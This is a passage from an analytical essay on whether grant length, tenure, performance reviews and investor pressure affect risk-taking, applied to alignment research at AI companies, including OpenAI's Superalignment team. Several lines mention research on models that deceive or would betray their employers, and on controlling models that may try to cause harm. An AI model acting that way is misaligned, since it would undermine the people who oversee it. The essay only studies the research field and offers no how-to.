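Prestige seems to matter less. If becoming an investigator simply made a scientist more famous, citations to their older papers should have risen too, but a separate study found only a very modest increase. Better students may also be part of the explanation. The investigators trained an average of 1.1 future winners of the early-career prizes, against 0.2 for the comparison group, so ambitious young researchers may have sought out their laboratories. If so, the long appointments encouraged exploration partly by attracting adventurous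 staff.

Scientists could not apply directly to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. Their universities could nominate only a few of them, which makes it less likely that natural risk-takers selected themselves into the programme. Azoulay and colleagues still cannot rule out that the panel recognised risk-takers.

They also doubt that the programme would work as well at a much larger scale, because it accepts only exceptional scientists and its reviews take up much of other exceptional scientists' time. A leading AI company might meet these requirements better than the NIH does, since it has already selected its researchers carefully and has experts on hand to review them. It is less clear that those experts would be as patient.

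### A longer grant and nothing else

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute has since extended its terms from five years to seven, arguing that stable support lets researchers take more risks. Because its programme changes many things at once, we can't tell from its results whether the extra years matter. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) tried to isolate the effect of length by asking professors what they would do with a hypothetical grant.

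The survey was emailed to 131,672 professors at about 150 American research institutions, in fields from engineering to the humanities, and the analysis used answers from 4,175. Each professor read about a hypothetical grant of between $100,000 and $2 million, lasting between two and ten years, with the amount and length chosen at random. The money could go to any research project. The professors then picked, from a list of five, the two most important changes the grant would let them make.

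The grant lengths were random, so professors offered ten years should have been similar to those offered two, and any systematic difference in their answers should come from the length. The last column below shows the effect of doubling a grant's length, calculated from Myers and Tham's estimates.

| Change in research | Share who chose it | Effect of doubling the length |
|---|---|---|
| Work faster | 36% | −3.9 points |
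| Pursue riskier projects | 53% | +0.8 points |
| Pursue projects further from current work | 33% | +0.6 points |
| Expand ongoing projects | 61% | +1.2 points |
| Improve accuracy or reliability | 17% | +1.2 points |

Only the effect on speed was statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimate for risk is precise enough to rule out a large average effect, since the 95% range for a doubling runs from about −1 to +3 points. Myers and Tham calculate that more realistic changes of 15% to 30% in the size or length of grants would shift the choice of any strategy by only one or two points.

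The average effect on risk-taking was small, but it differed between professors with tenure, meaning a permanent job, and those without it. The effect of doubling the grant's length was about seven points higher for tenured professors than for the others. Since 59% of the sample had tenure and the overall effect was close to zero, a rough calculation gives an increase of about four points for tenured professors and a decrease of about three for the rest. Myers and Tham suggest that professors without tenure may be evaluated too soon for a longer grant to make a difference to them. But tenured professors also tend to have better reputations and more resources, and the survey doesn't show which of these factors matters.

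The professors did not seem to want more time much. In a second exercise, they were willing to give up only about $57,000, or 7% of an average grant, to make the grant last another year. They may not feel very constrained by the length of any one grant if they expect to win others.

The professors' real choices might differ from these answers for several reasons. They gave up nothing by saying that a grant would lead them to riskier projects, and more than half said so, perhaps partly because it sounds admirable. They also had to decide for themselves what "riskier" meant. Each had to choose exactly two changes, so the survey measures their priorities, not how much risk they would take. Only about 3% of those contacted finished the survey, although Myers and Tham found that respondents' institutions and publication records were similar to everyone else's, and they corrected for differences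 in willingness to answer.

The imaginary grant also lacked much of what made the Howard Hughes programme unusual, including lenient renewal, expert feedback and two years of phase-out funding. So the survey doesn't contradict Azoulay and colleagues. It suggests that these features, or the type of scientist Howard Hughes appoints, may account for much of what they found.

### What professors do after tenure

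Tenure increases job security much more than any grant does. American professors eligible for it usually spend several years on probation, after which the university either gives them a permanent post or makes them leave. If the threat of dismissal keeps researchers cautious, they should become bolder once they have tenure.

*Tenure and research trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tracked more than 12,000 professors in 15 disciplines over the five years before tenure and the five years after it. Publication rates rose steeply during probation and usually peaked just before tenure. They also became more alike across professors as the decision approached, then spread out again, as one might expect if everyone had been trying to meet the same standard. The study found no such shift among people from similar doctoral programmes who had gone to Europe or to American government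 laboratories, so the deadline probably affected how much people published and when.

After tenure, professors' papers were more likely to combine earlier research in unusual ways. Around two-thirds of professors began at least one new topic, but nearly all of them also kept at least one old topic. They seem to have added risky projects to their safe work rather than abandoned it. A smaller share of their papers reached the most cited 5%. Papers on new topics did better than papers that continued the old ones, so branching out alone does not explain the decline.

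Some of the decline may also be temporary, because novel papers tend to gain citations slowly, and many that professors wrote after tenure were still recent when Tripodi and colleagues counted citations.

Dashun Wang, a coauthor of the study, says in Kellogg Insight's *Is Tenure a Golden Age for Research?* that tenure "appears to mark an inflection point". This holds for the number of papers, but novelty rose more gradually, with no obvious break at tenure, so growing experience or reputation could be responsible. The study can't establish that job security caused the change, because it includes only people who got tenure and tenure can't be assigned at random.

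Economists show a less encouraging pattern. Brogaard, Engelberg and Van Wesep (2018), in *Do Economists Swing for the Fences after Tenure?*, studied people who had worked at leading American economics and finance departments. They called a paper a "home run" if it was among the most cited 10% for its year and a "bomb" if it was among the least cited 10%. For the main analysis they followed 980 economists from five years before tenure to ten years after:

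| Output per economist | First two years after tenure | Next eight years |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | −30% | −15% |
| Home runs | −30% | −35% |

The early drop is partly due to timing, because universities tend to grant tenure just after a run of success that was unlikely to last. The later decline is more informative. Over the eight years of that decline, the number of rarely cited papers ("bombs") rose by 35%. The chance that a paper would be highly cited (a "home run") fell from about 20% in the year of tenure to 15% ten years later.

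Brogaard and colleagues tested several explanations other than reduced risk-taking. Administrative duties might leave less time for research, but busy professors would presumably drop their least promising papers first, and those became more common after tenure. Tenured economists were no more likely to work with new co-authors or publish in new subjects. The pattern held when papers had at least ten years to accumulate citations, and among economists who began their careers at elite universities. Brogaard and colleagues conclude that tenured economists take fewer risks.

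However, citations alone can't establish this. Successful risk-taking should produce more papers at both extremes, as it appeared to do among the Howard Hughes investigators. The economists had fewer great papers and more poor ones, which could mean either that they worked less hard on each paper or that they tried bolder ideas that mostly failed. They didn't move into new subjects, which counts somewhat against the second explanation, but an economist can attempt something very difficult without changing subject.

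The type of research may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Tripodi and colleagues found that publication rates fell after tenure in economics, business, mathematics, sociology and political science, but not in laboratory sciences. A laboratory head has students and junior staff to support and grants to renew, so tenure removes only one of several pressures to publish. Mathematicians and economists depend less on staff and grants. Conceptual alignment researchers, who also work with arguments and proofs, may be more like mathematicians. If so, a permanent job might free them to attempt harder problems but also make it easier to slow down.

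### Length or security

A longer grant or appointment probably does little for a scientist who faces another important decision before it ends. A five-year grant, for instance, won't reassure a professor whose tenure decision is two years away. This would explain why only tenured professors said they would take more risks with longer grants. It would also explain how Howard Hughes could have a large effect with terms not much longer than the NIH's. Its investigators had little reason to fear the first review, and if a later one went badly, they had two years to find other money.

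Early-career winners of European Research Council grants took more risks afterwards than unsuccessful applicants did, but Ke and colleagues report no such effect among established scientists. This is some evidence that permanent job security isn't essential for risk-taking, since otherwise the established scientists should have responded more. A large, prestigious grant may give young scientists some of the security that established ones already have. The unsuccessful applicants may also have become more cautious, which would explain part of the gap.

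The Japanese study of competitive grants and internal funding fits better with the idea that security matters. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (Schweiger, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that competitive grants were associated with less novel work among junior researchers but more novel work among senior ones. The Japanese study also could not establish cause and effect, and it compared sources of money, not lengths of time.

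Job security alone doesn't seem to be enough to produce outstanding research. Economists with permanent jobs produced fewer outstanding papers, whereas Howard Hughes investigators, who could still lose their appointments, produced more. The investigators faced a strict second review that rewarded exceptional work. This is close to the best incentive scheme in Manso's model, which tolerates early failure and rewards later success. *Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024) also emphasises the value of awarding grants in stages, which is hard to reconcile with leaving researchers alone for a decade.

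Researchers at AI companies are like professors without tenure in that a poor rating can threaten their jobs well before they finish a slow project. A company that promised to fund a project for three years but kept rating its researchers every six months would be offering something like a long grant before tenure. On this evidence, the promise might do little to change which projects they chose. But an alignment researcher who could easily find another good job would have security that many junior biologists lack, and might risk a slow project anyway.

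All these studies concern much longer periods than a company's review cycle. The shortest grant in Myers and Tham's survey lasted two years, and even the NIH grants described as short gave biologists enough time for at least several annual reviews. Moving from a six-month review cycle to a yearly one could have a larger effect than adding a year to a five-year grant, particularly in a field where many experiments take only weeks. It could also have almost no effect if the projects that researchers avoid need five years.

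## How investors' expectations reach a safety team

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute pays its biologists from an endowment and has no shareholders, so it can wait a decade for results. AI companies depend on investors, who may be less patient. If the pressure for quick results comes from investors, a company's alignment researchers would still feel it even if the company doubled the length of its review cycle.

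Investors' expectations would affect a safety team indirectly. Financial results or a funding round would affect a company's product deadlines, which would affect how it divides computing power and staff. Those decisions would shape each team's goals and, finally, each researcher's performance rating.

### Who pays for the research

Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Microsoft have been listed on the stock market for years. American rules currently require listed companies to file a financial report every quarter, as Newsfile's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies* (2026) explains. Those reports cover the whole company, and an alignment team is too small to affect profits much. The founders of Alphabet and Meta also hold shares with extra votes, so other investors can't easily outvote them, but Microsoft's leaders don't have this protection.

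Anthropic is now a listed company too. Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it had filed to sell shares to the public, and trading began on 19 November. It raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Dina (2026) reports in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that on the first day, an investment firm published a target price of $150 for the shares, and employees could sell 10% of theirs.

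Anthropic has some room to be patient. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had $131 billion on hand before the share sale and had taken in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. Its founders will keep most of the control through a special class of share. But Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, so it needs its revenue to keep growing very fast. Revenue rose 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, which Mowshowitz said "was not good growth".

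OpenAI is still private and doesn't have to publish quarterly results. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, it reorganised as a for-profit company in October 2025, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation now owns 26% of it. Private companies still answer to their investors. Primack (2026) points out in *Anthropic files for its IPO* that the big AI companies need more investment because their revenue isn't keeping up with their spending. A private company that has to persuade investors to fund it again next year may well be under more pressure than a listed one with plenty of cash.

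### From financial results to ratings

There is some evidence about what happens at each step between investors and researchers, but the connections between the steps are mostly inferred.

| Step | Evidence | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Finances and strategy | Anthropic told investors it will lose to rivals unless its AI helps to improve itself | A poor quarter changes which research the company wants |
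| Product deadlines | Google DeepMind's safety team tests every model before launch | Investors set the pace of launches, and rivals alone would not |
| Computing power and staff | OpenAI's research leaders rank projects every one to two months | Commercial projects get chips ahead of safety projects because of investors |
| Team goals | Google DeepMind's safety team wants people who can get safeguards into Gemini | The team would choose slower goals if investors were more patient |
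| Individual ratings | Meta and Google tie bonuses to ratings | Researchers get lower ratings for projects that don't help the finances |

No public account seems to follow a single alignment project through all five steps. Competition between companies could also produce most of the same behaviour, since a company whose rival releases a better model has a reason to hurry even without pressure from investors.

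Investors' expectations reach researchers more directly through employee shares, which give researchers a personal interest in the company's value. A researcher who can't sell for several years has a reason to think about the company's long-term success. But the share price depends mostly on commercial success, and it doesn't measure whether an alignment method works on systems more capable than people.

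### What studies of other companies have found

Economists have studied investors and corporate research for decades, though not at AI companies. They mostly count patents and how often later patents cite them. Alignment researchers publish papers and online posts more often than they file patents, so these studies are at best a rough guide to alignment research.

The pay of research managers seems to matter. In *Innovation and Incentives*, Lerner and Wulf (2007) studied how large American companies paid their heads of research and development from the late 1980s, when companies began tying that pay more closely to business goals. Among companies with centralised research, those that gave more long-term pay, such as share options, had more heavily cited patents. Short-term bonuses had no clear relationship with innovation. Deferred pay could make research heads more willing to protect slow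 projects, but companies that plan ambitious research may also be more likely to offer it. The study is also limited evidence about the staff below the research heads, who may still have to show results every six months.

Patient investors may help too. In *Tolerance for Failure and Corporate Innovation* (2014), Tian and Wang measured venture capital firms' tolerance for failure by how long they kept funding start-ups that eventually failed. Among companies that went public, those backed by more tolerant firms produced more patents and more heavily cited ones, especially where the risk of failure was high. Tian and Wang tested whether tolerant investors simply picked more inventive companies and concluded that this did not explain the result. They also found that venture capital firms were less tolerant when they were short of money or had their own reputations to build.

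*Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) examines what happens to a company's research after it joins the stock market. Because listed and private companies differ in many other ways, Bernstein compared companies that went public with companies that filed to do so and then withdrew. Some of those that withdrew were probably in worse shape, so the study relied on movements in the Nasdaq index during the two months after each filing. A falling market makes a company more likely to withdraw, but there is no obvious reason why two months of falling share prices should affect the quality of its inventions years later.

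Companies that went public produced about as many patents as they would have if they had stayed private, but each patent received about 40% fewer citations. Many of the best inventors left, and those who stayed produced less influential work. But the companies also hired new inventors and bought inventions from other firms, so the findings describe a change in how they innovated as much as a decline.

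This study is probably the most relevant to Anthropic, but investors' impatience is only one possible explanation for its results. Inventors who can finally sell their shares may instead leave because they are rich. Anthropic has been listed for just over two weeks, so it is too early to look for either effect there.

Shareholders can also make risky research safer for executives. In *Innovation and Institutional Ownership*, Aghion, Van Reenen and Zingales (2013) found more innovation at companies where large institutions, such as pension funds, owned more of the shares. Chief executives at those companies were less likely to lose their jobs when profits fell. One explanation is that big investors have the resources to find out whether a bad year was the executive's fault. They would then play the same role as a manager who understands a researcher's work well enough to defend a slow project.

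### Quarterly and half-yearly reports

The closest corporate parallel to a short review cycle is a short reporting period. American companies moved from annual to half-yearly and then quarterly reports at different times between 1950 and 1970. In *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (2018), Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam compared companies that began to report more often with others whose schedule stayed the same, and found that the first group cut investment substantially. Fu, Kraft and colleagues studied the same period in *Financial Reporting Frequency and Corporate Innovation* (2020) and found that more frequent reports also reduced innovation.

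More recent evidence from Britain is different. Britain began to require quarterly reports in 2007 and stopped in 2014, and Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal, in *Consequences of Mandatory Quarterly Reporting* (2017), found no clear effect on investment from either change. The British rules let companies describe their quarter in words instead of giving full accounts, which may have put less pressure on managers. Many companies also kept reporting quarterly after the requirement ended.

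The United States may soon run a similar test. On 5 May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, proposed letting companies report every six months. Cohen, Downes and Schollmeyer (2026) write in *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting* that the new half-yearly form would contain the same types of information as the quarterly one. The rule was still a proposal on 24 November, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) described a group of professors who think the SEC overstates the benefits and understates the harms. Zach (2026) writes in *US regulators want to make corporate earnings reports less frequent* that no federal rule proposal has ever met so much opposition.

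The case for less frequent reporting, according to an article from the Cato Institute, is that managers who report every three months may chase quarterly profits at the expense of later ones. An essay from Chicago Booth adds that outsiders see a company's earnings but don't fully understand the risks it is taking. People in a calibration meeting have much the same difficulty judging a researcher whose work only the direct manager understands. But the Chicago Booth essay also accepts that less frequent reports would probably weaken market discipline. K. Ramesh, an accounting professor quoted by Rice Business, supports letting companies choose how often to report because they differ so much in size, industry and complexity.

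Other scholars blame companies' profit forecasts instead. The Regulatory Review's *Assessing the Frequency of Quarterly Earnings Reports* (2022) describes law professor James Park's proposal to make companies publish quarterly forecasts and the assumptions behind them, so that investors would react less to small surprises. Forecasts could affect a safety team because a company that has promised investors a certain profit has a reason to move people and chips to whatever will deliver it.

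*The Forecast on Quarterly Reporting*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, predicts from European and British experience that half-yearly reports would have smaller benefits and harms than supporters and critics expect. They might do even less for alignment research. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that OpenAI reassessed its teams' computing power every quarter, though the company has never had to publish quarterly results.

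### The Superalignment team

OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months, although it had a four-year goal, a public promise of resources and two well-known leaders. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an interview with Filan, Leike explained that the team wanted to solve the alignment of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by mid-2027. It would first build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, make sure that people could trust it, and then have it work on aligning more capable systems.

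For this, OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that the team never got close to that amount. OpenAI's leaders also routinely refused its requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. In December 2023, the team still published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. The following May, OpenAI broke up the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people.

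One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. The source gave three possible readings, which would have led to very different budgets:

| Reading of the pledge | Each of the first three years | Fourth year |
|---|---|---|
| The full share every year | 20% | 20% |
| The share spread evenly | 5% | 5% |
| Most of it at the end | 1% or 2% | 14% to 17% |

The fourth-year figure in the last row is what OpenAI would have needed to bring the total to 20%. Four people who worked on or with the team later told *The New Yorker*, in an article that Mowshowitz quotes, that the team actually received 1% to 2% of the company's computing power. It is hard to believe that OpenAI was still on course to keep its promise when it closed the team, though the most generous reading allows for it, because Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, reportedly told Leike that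 the commitment had never been realistic.

The arrangement also had the weakness that Manso's model predicts for an employer that can commit to only one period at a time. The team's goal ran for four years, but its chips came from a budget that the company could change every three months, so starting a project that would need a lot of computing power in the third year was risky.

Researchers on the team believed that OpenAI was keeping its better chips for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. One said that most of the team's computing power came from the oldest chips. When Leike resigned, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". These accounts are good evidence that the team was short of chips and some evidence that products came first. They are weaker evidence of investors' influence, since a company's leaders may put products first because they want to. Nobody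 has publicly tied the refusals to a particular funding round or launch.

Conflict among OpenAI's leaders made the team's shortage of computing power worse. In November 2023 Sutskever voted as a board member to dismiss chief executive Sam Altman. Altman was back within days, but Sutskever never returned to work. According to Kahn's sources, his absence left the team without the only member who had enough influence to argue for its share of computing power. Five sources said the shortage grew worse after the board fight, while another said the team had been short of chips from the start. If so, the conflict can't have caused the original shortage, although it may have removed any chance of fixing it.

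Leike and OpenAI's leaders also disagreed about research. According to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*, Leike wrote that he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities "for quite some time". Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that the company needed "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn took this to mean more testing of models in development and less theoretical work on future ones. Leaders with that view might have given the team few chips even if money had been no concern.

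Competition from commercial work probably best explains the early shortage, if there was one, and the board fight probably best explains the later decline. The immediate cause of the team's closure may have been simpler, since both of its leaders left within days of each other. Performance reviews don't seem to have played much part, because Kahn's sources complained about chips, not ratings. The team was closed even though it had published a clear result within five months.

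OpenAI moved the work into its wider research organisation, according to Goldman (2024). Leike went to Anthropic, and by August Fortune (2024) had named eight more researchers who had left, including John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder. OpenAI later closed two other teams with similar-sounding purposes, AGI Readiness in October 2024 and Mission Alignment in February 2026. Neither closure ended a programme of alignment research, because AGI Readiness mainly gave policy advice and Mission Alignment mainly explained the company's mission. Alignment research continued elsewhere in the company, including the 2025 follow-up to the emergent misalignment experiments.

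## What alignment researchers work on, and whether reviews explain it

If performance reviews push alignment researchers towards quick, measurable projects, such projects should be more common at companies than elsewhere. They are common at companies, but they also dominate at universities and small research groups, where nobody receives a company rating. Reviews therefore can't be the whole explanation.

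### Counting the topics

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten academic conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found 2,182 on AI safety. Most of those came from outside the leading AI companies. The two sets of categories match only roughly:

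| Topic | Three companies | Ten conferences |
|---|---|---|
| Training and supervising models with feedback | 39% | 23% |
| Interpretability | 24% | 35% |
| Resistance to attacks and unusual inputs | 13% | 25% |
| Testing for dangerous or harmful behaviour | 11% | 5% |
| The most theoretical category | 3% | 2% |

Neither count has a category for conceptual work. Delaney and colleagues' closest category is "safety by design", which has two papers and includes attempts to prove formally that a system will behave in certain ways. Silva and Oduro's closest is "agent foundations", the mathematical study of goal-directed agents, which has 37 papers. In both counts, a conceptual paper on how people should supervise AI systems would fall under supervision, alongside the experiments. Both counts also leave out online posts.

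About 94% of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's data relied on automated metrics, such as benchmark scores. A paper that consists entirely of argument or proof would presumably use none, so no more than about 6% of the papers, or 135, are likely to be purely conceptual.

Agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers accepted at the conferences in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. These percentages correspond to six of 34 papers in 2020 and about eight papers in 2025. Over the same period, the rest of the field grew from 28 papers a year to nearly 1,300, so the mix could have changed this much even if no researcher had switched from theory to experiments.

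These figures depend heavily on what counts as safety. Silva and Oduro compared their results with another classification of overlapping conferences and found that only 27% of the papers labeled safety research there fell into their own safety category. A second language model agreed with the first about a paper's broad topic 85% of the time. Errors of that size could easily change the count in a category with 37 papers, but correcting them couldn't make theory a large part of the field.

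Headcounts show a similar pattern. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists 68 active organisations with about 620 full-time technical staff, of whom 12 work at groups labelled as agent foundations or theoretical research. The paper gives each organisation only one label, so it counts all 40 people listed at Anthropic as interpretability researchers and misses any conceptual work they do.

The biggest loss of theorists on that list happened at a nonprofit, so an AI company's performance reviews did not cause it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where much of modern alignment research began, had ten people working on agent foundations, more than all the surviving agent-foundations groups combined. The analysis dates the end of that work to 2024 and lists MIRI as an advocacy organisation after that.

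### Whom safety teams want to hire

In late 2025, MATS, a programme that connects new safety researchers with mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. MATS divides researchers into "Iterators", who quickly run experiments on an established research agenda; "Connectors", who create new approaches; and "Amplifiers", who manage and support other people's research. Technical organisations mostly wanted Iterators, but a majority expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the experimental work.

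An earlier MATS report, from 2024, broke these preferences down by type of employer. Safety teams at the leading companies most wanted Iterators, as did safety organisations with fewer than ten staff. Safety organisations with 10 to 30 staff most wanted Amplifiers. If performance ratings at companies were the main reason for wanting fast experimenters, the smallest organisations should have had different priorities.

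Organisations want Iterators partly because a single new idea can occupy many people. MATS told a reader that most organisations start with one Connector who has a new agenda, and everyone else iterates on it. A field organised like this would hire mostly Iterators even if its leaders thought conceptual work was extremely important.

Another reason is a shortage of supervisors. Senior researchers can mentor only a few people each, so organisations prefer to hire those who can contribute with little help. Many judge this from fellowships, which often last three months. According to MATS, three months is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who works well only under close supervision. It is long enough to see whether someone can finish an experiment, so selection probably favours experimenters even when employers also want independence.

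Safety teams still seem to value people who can think conceptually. MATS found that "research taste", which includes the ability to spot promising directions, was perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop. In early 2025, Google DeepMind's safety team told applicants that it would look for the ability to reason about AI systems nobody has built yet. It did not expect them to arrive with a plan for solving alignment. The team seems to want conceptual ability mostly for shorter projects.

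Selection and reviews can also reinforce each other. A company that hires people who enjoy fast experiments will have less trouble with half-yearly reviews, because most of its staff would have chosen short projects anyway. The reviews may also deter researchers who prefer slow work from applying. The lack of slow projects would then be partly an effect of reviews, even if no employee changed projects because of one.

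### Five explanations

Besides review cycles and selection, there are at least three other explanations for the mix: researchers may think little time remains, they may think that experiments on real models teach more, or companies may prefer work that improves their products. The five differ in where and when they predict that conceptual work will be scarce:

| Explanation | Where or when conceptual work should be scarce |
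|---|---|
| Review cycles | At companies with frequent ratings, more than elsewhere |
| Little time remains | Among people who expect powerful AI soon, whoever employs them |
| Experiments teach more | Everywhere, once there were capable models to experiment on |
| Selection | Among people who entered through short trials and fellowships |
| Commercial usefulness | At companies, where conceptual work has no use in a product |

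The counts of papers and staff fit the second, third and fourth of these predictions better than the first. But the counts aren't conclusive, because the field's growth, its short forecasts and its best models all came in the same few years.

### The turn to experiments

In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo (2026) dates the field's turn towards experiments to around the founding of OpenAI in late 2015, when Open Philanthropy, a large funder, was also becoming active in the field. Ngo worked at DeepMind and later at OpenAI, and knew many of the people involved.

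Ngo gives much of the credit to arguments, especially those of Paul Christiano, who later worked at OpenAI. Christiano thought people might build AI as capable as themselves by extending existing methods, without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He also expected progress to be fairly gradual. If both were true, researchers could study alignment on systems that resembled the dangerous ones instead of waiting for a theory of intelligence. Ngo thinks events have largely supported both predictions.

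But he doesn't think they made theory unnecessary. Even if a company builds a powerful system without understanding intelligence, someone else's understanding of it might help to align the system. People can also accept Christiano's premises without giving up theory. Christiano himself later founded ARC, which has spent years on mathematical methods for estimating rare failures.

Anthropic argued for experiments in its first paper, which Ngo quotes. It wrote that most alignment research was either narrow or "rather speculative and theoretical". It argued that capable language models now existed, so it was time to tackle the problem directly, and that anyone who could do that needed "a good excuse for not doing so".

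The timing makes it unlikely that reviews caused the original turn to empirical work, which began when OpenAI was a new nonprofit and several years before Anthropic existed. DeepMind is a less clear case because Google already owned it, but Ngo remembers its safety team in 2018 as an outlier there, mainly hiring people without a traditional machine-learning background. Reviews may have helped keep empirical work dominant later, once the companies had thousands of staff and formal rating systems.

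Ngo also blames incentives, though different ones. He argues that many people in the field wanted to do something that felt important, and that the biggest opportunities came with money, prestige and closeness to power. In his view, people could nearly always find an argument that the attractive option was also best for the world. He says such motives were a large part of why he joined OpenAI.

Ngo's history is both a memoir and an argument that "alignment research" lost most of its meaning as its methods spread into ordinary AI development. He deliberately puts less weight on people's stated motives than is usual in his community, so his account is more reliable on the order of events than on why other people acted as they did. He does not dismiss empirical work in general, and he praises some of Anthropic's early interpretability research as scientifically valuable.

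Experimental results can also change what researchers think is worth doing. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published disappointing results for sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a network's activity into parts that people can understand, and gave the tool a lower priority. The team later argued for a more pragmatic approach, and Arb Research lists both the paper and that argument. The team seems to have moved towards measurable work because its more ambitious tools had done badly. But it judged the tools by how much they helped with practical tasks, and a team with ten years to work on the problem might have chosen a different test.

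Rohin Shah has given his own reasons for preferring modest projects at Google DeepMind. He calls them "roofshots", rather than "moonshots" that aim for a breakthrough. He argues that someone needs to foresee a lot of fairly obvious safety work and do it well, and that a steady series of roofshots will achieve more than a moonshot in less time. He estimated that these views drive about half of the team's priorities, but called this a "completely made up number".

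Shah's reasons would lead to much the same choice of projects as ratings would, but they don't depend on ratings. The team concentrates on work that Google can use or that needs a big company's resources, such as large amounts of computing power. Shah used to think the team should do whatever seemed most important, because its researchers were so good, but later decided that plenty of important work needed those resources and that the alternatives weren't hugely more important. Google's tools also made large experiments unusually practical, while researchers could study tiny models faster with outside software.

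### Work that also improves the product

Training with human feedback is the largest category in Delaney and colleagues' count, and it has the clearest commercial value. Researchers developed the technique to make AI follow people's wishes, and it turned out to make chatbots much more useful. Ngo cites an OpenAI result in which people preferred the answers of a model trained with feedback to those of one more than 100 times larger that had learned only from examples.

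Ngo describes the same pattern at all three companies. OpenAI's alignment researchers worked on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, partly because they thought looking things up would make it more honest. It was the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, which one researcher described to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". At DeepMind, a project to align chatbots helped lead to Gemini. Anthropic's early alignment papers described the forerunners of Claude, its main product.

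A company can encourage projects like these without performance reviews by giving them more computing power and staff. Members of OpenAI's Superalignment team believed the company did this for products. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 and now runs ARC, told Transformer that the company still had room for research with no commercial application when he was there. He suspects that it is harder for researchers to stay insulated from commercial pressure now. If he is right, that pressure changed what researchers could do, and the company may have changed how it rated them only later, or not at all.

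A participant in an online discussion reported that Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, had said OpenAI was heavily biased towards work that also increases capabilities. This is a paraphrase, so its exact wording is weak evidence, and it doesn't specify whether the bias works through hiring, computing power or ratings. It may still be informative, because Ngo complains that most of OpenAI's alignment researchers, himself included, were unwilling to criticise the company in public, and names Gao as one of the few who now do better.

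Commercial usefulness explains the popularity of human feedback better than the popularity of interpretability. Interpretability may eventually help companies improve their models, but it has not produced anything like ChatGPT, and it makes up a larger share of conference papers than of the companies' own papers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributes the interest in one branch of interpretability to the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers, according to Transformer. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe gave a more lighthearted explanation in a 2024 paper, citing students' need for advisors, funders' need for grant recipients, and free pizza.

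To predict which topics companies would neglect, Delaney and colleagues asked how much each one would help a company's reputation, satisfy regulators or improve its products. They expected companies to have little new incentive to work on three topics: the safe interaction of several AI systems, safety by design, and "model organisms", which are deliberate demonstrations of deception or other bad behaviour. They had found only one company paper on model organisms.

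At least part of that forecast now looks too pessimistic. Arb Research's list for 2025 includes Anthropic's experiments on whether models would betray their employers and OpenAI's follow-up work on emergent misalignment, both of which arguably count as model organisms research. It also lists teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind working on "control", which means getting safe work out of a model that may be trying to cause harm. Delaney and colleagues had found no company papers on control.

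Companies took up new topics within about a year and a half, including one that seemed to offer them little commercial benefit. Reviews don't explain why those topics became popular when they did. But both topics can be studied with experiments that a small team can finish in months. Reviews might therefore have little influence on which dangers researchers study and more influence on the methods they use.

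### When results might come too late

A researcher who expects powerful AI soon has good reason to avoid slow projects, even with a permanent job and no reviews. In the two-researcher example, the safe project was worth 4.8 over three years and the slow one 6.0 when nobody faced dismissal. Those figures assume that a result is worth the same whenever it arrives.

Suppose instead that each year brings a 30% chance that any later results will come too late to matter, perhaps because companies have already built systems that the research was meant to make safe. The slow project produces its result after three years, so its value becomes

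0.3 × 20 × 0.7³ ≈ 2.1

The safe project has an 80% chance of a result worth 1 at the end of each half-year, and the early results lose less of their value:

0.8 × (0.7^0.5 + 0.7^1 + 0.7^1.5 + 0.7^2 + 0.7^2.5 + 0.7^3) ≈ 2.7

The safe project is now the better choice. Other assumptions give these values:

| Yearly chance that later results come too late | Safe project | Slow project |
|---|---|---|
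| 0% | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| 10% | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 0.8 |

The projects are equally valuable if the chance of being too late is about 16% a year, which reaches 50% within roughly four years. At 30% a year, it reaches 50% within two.

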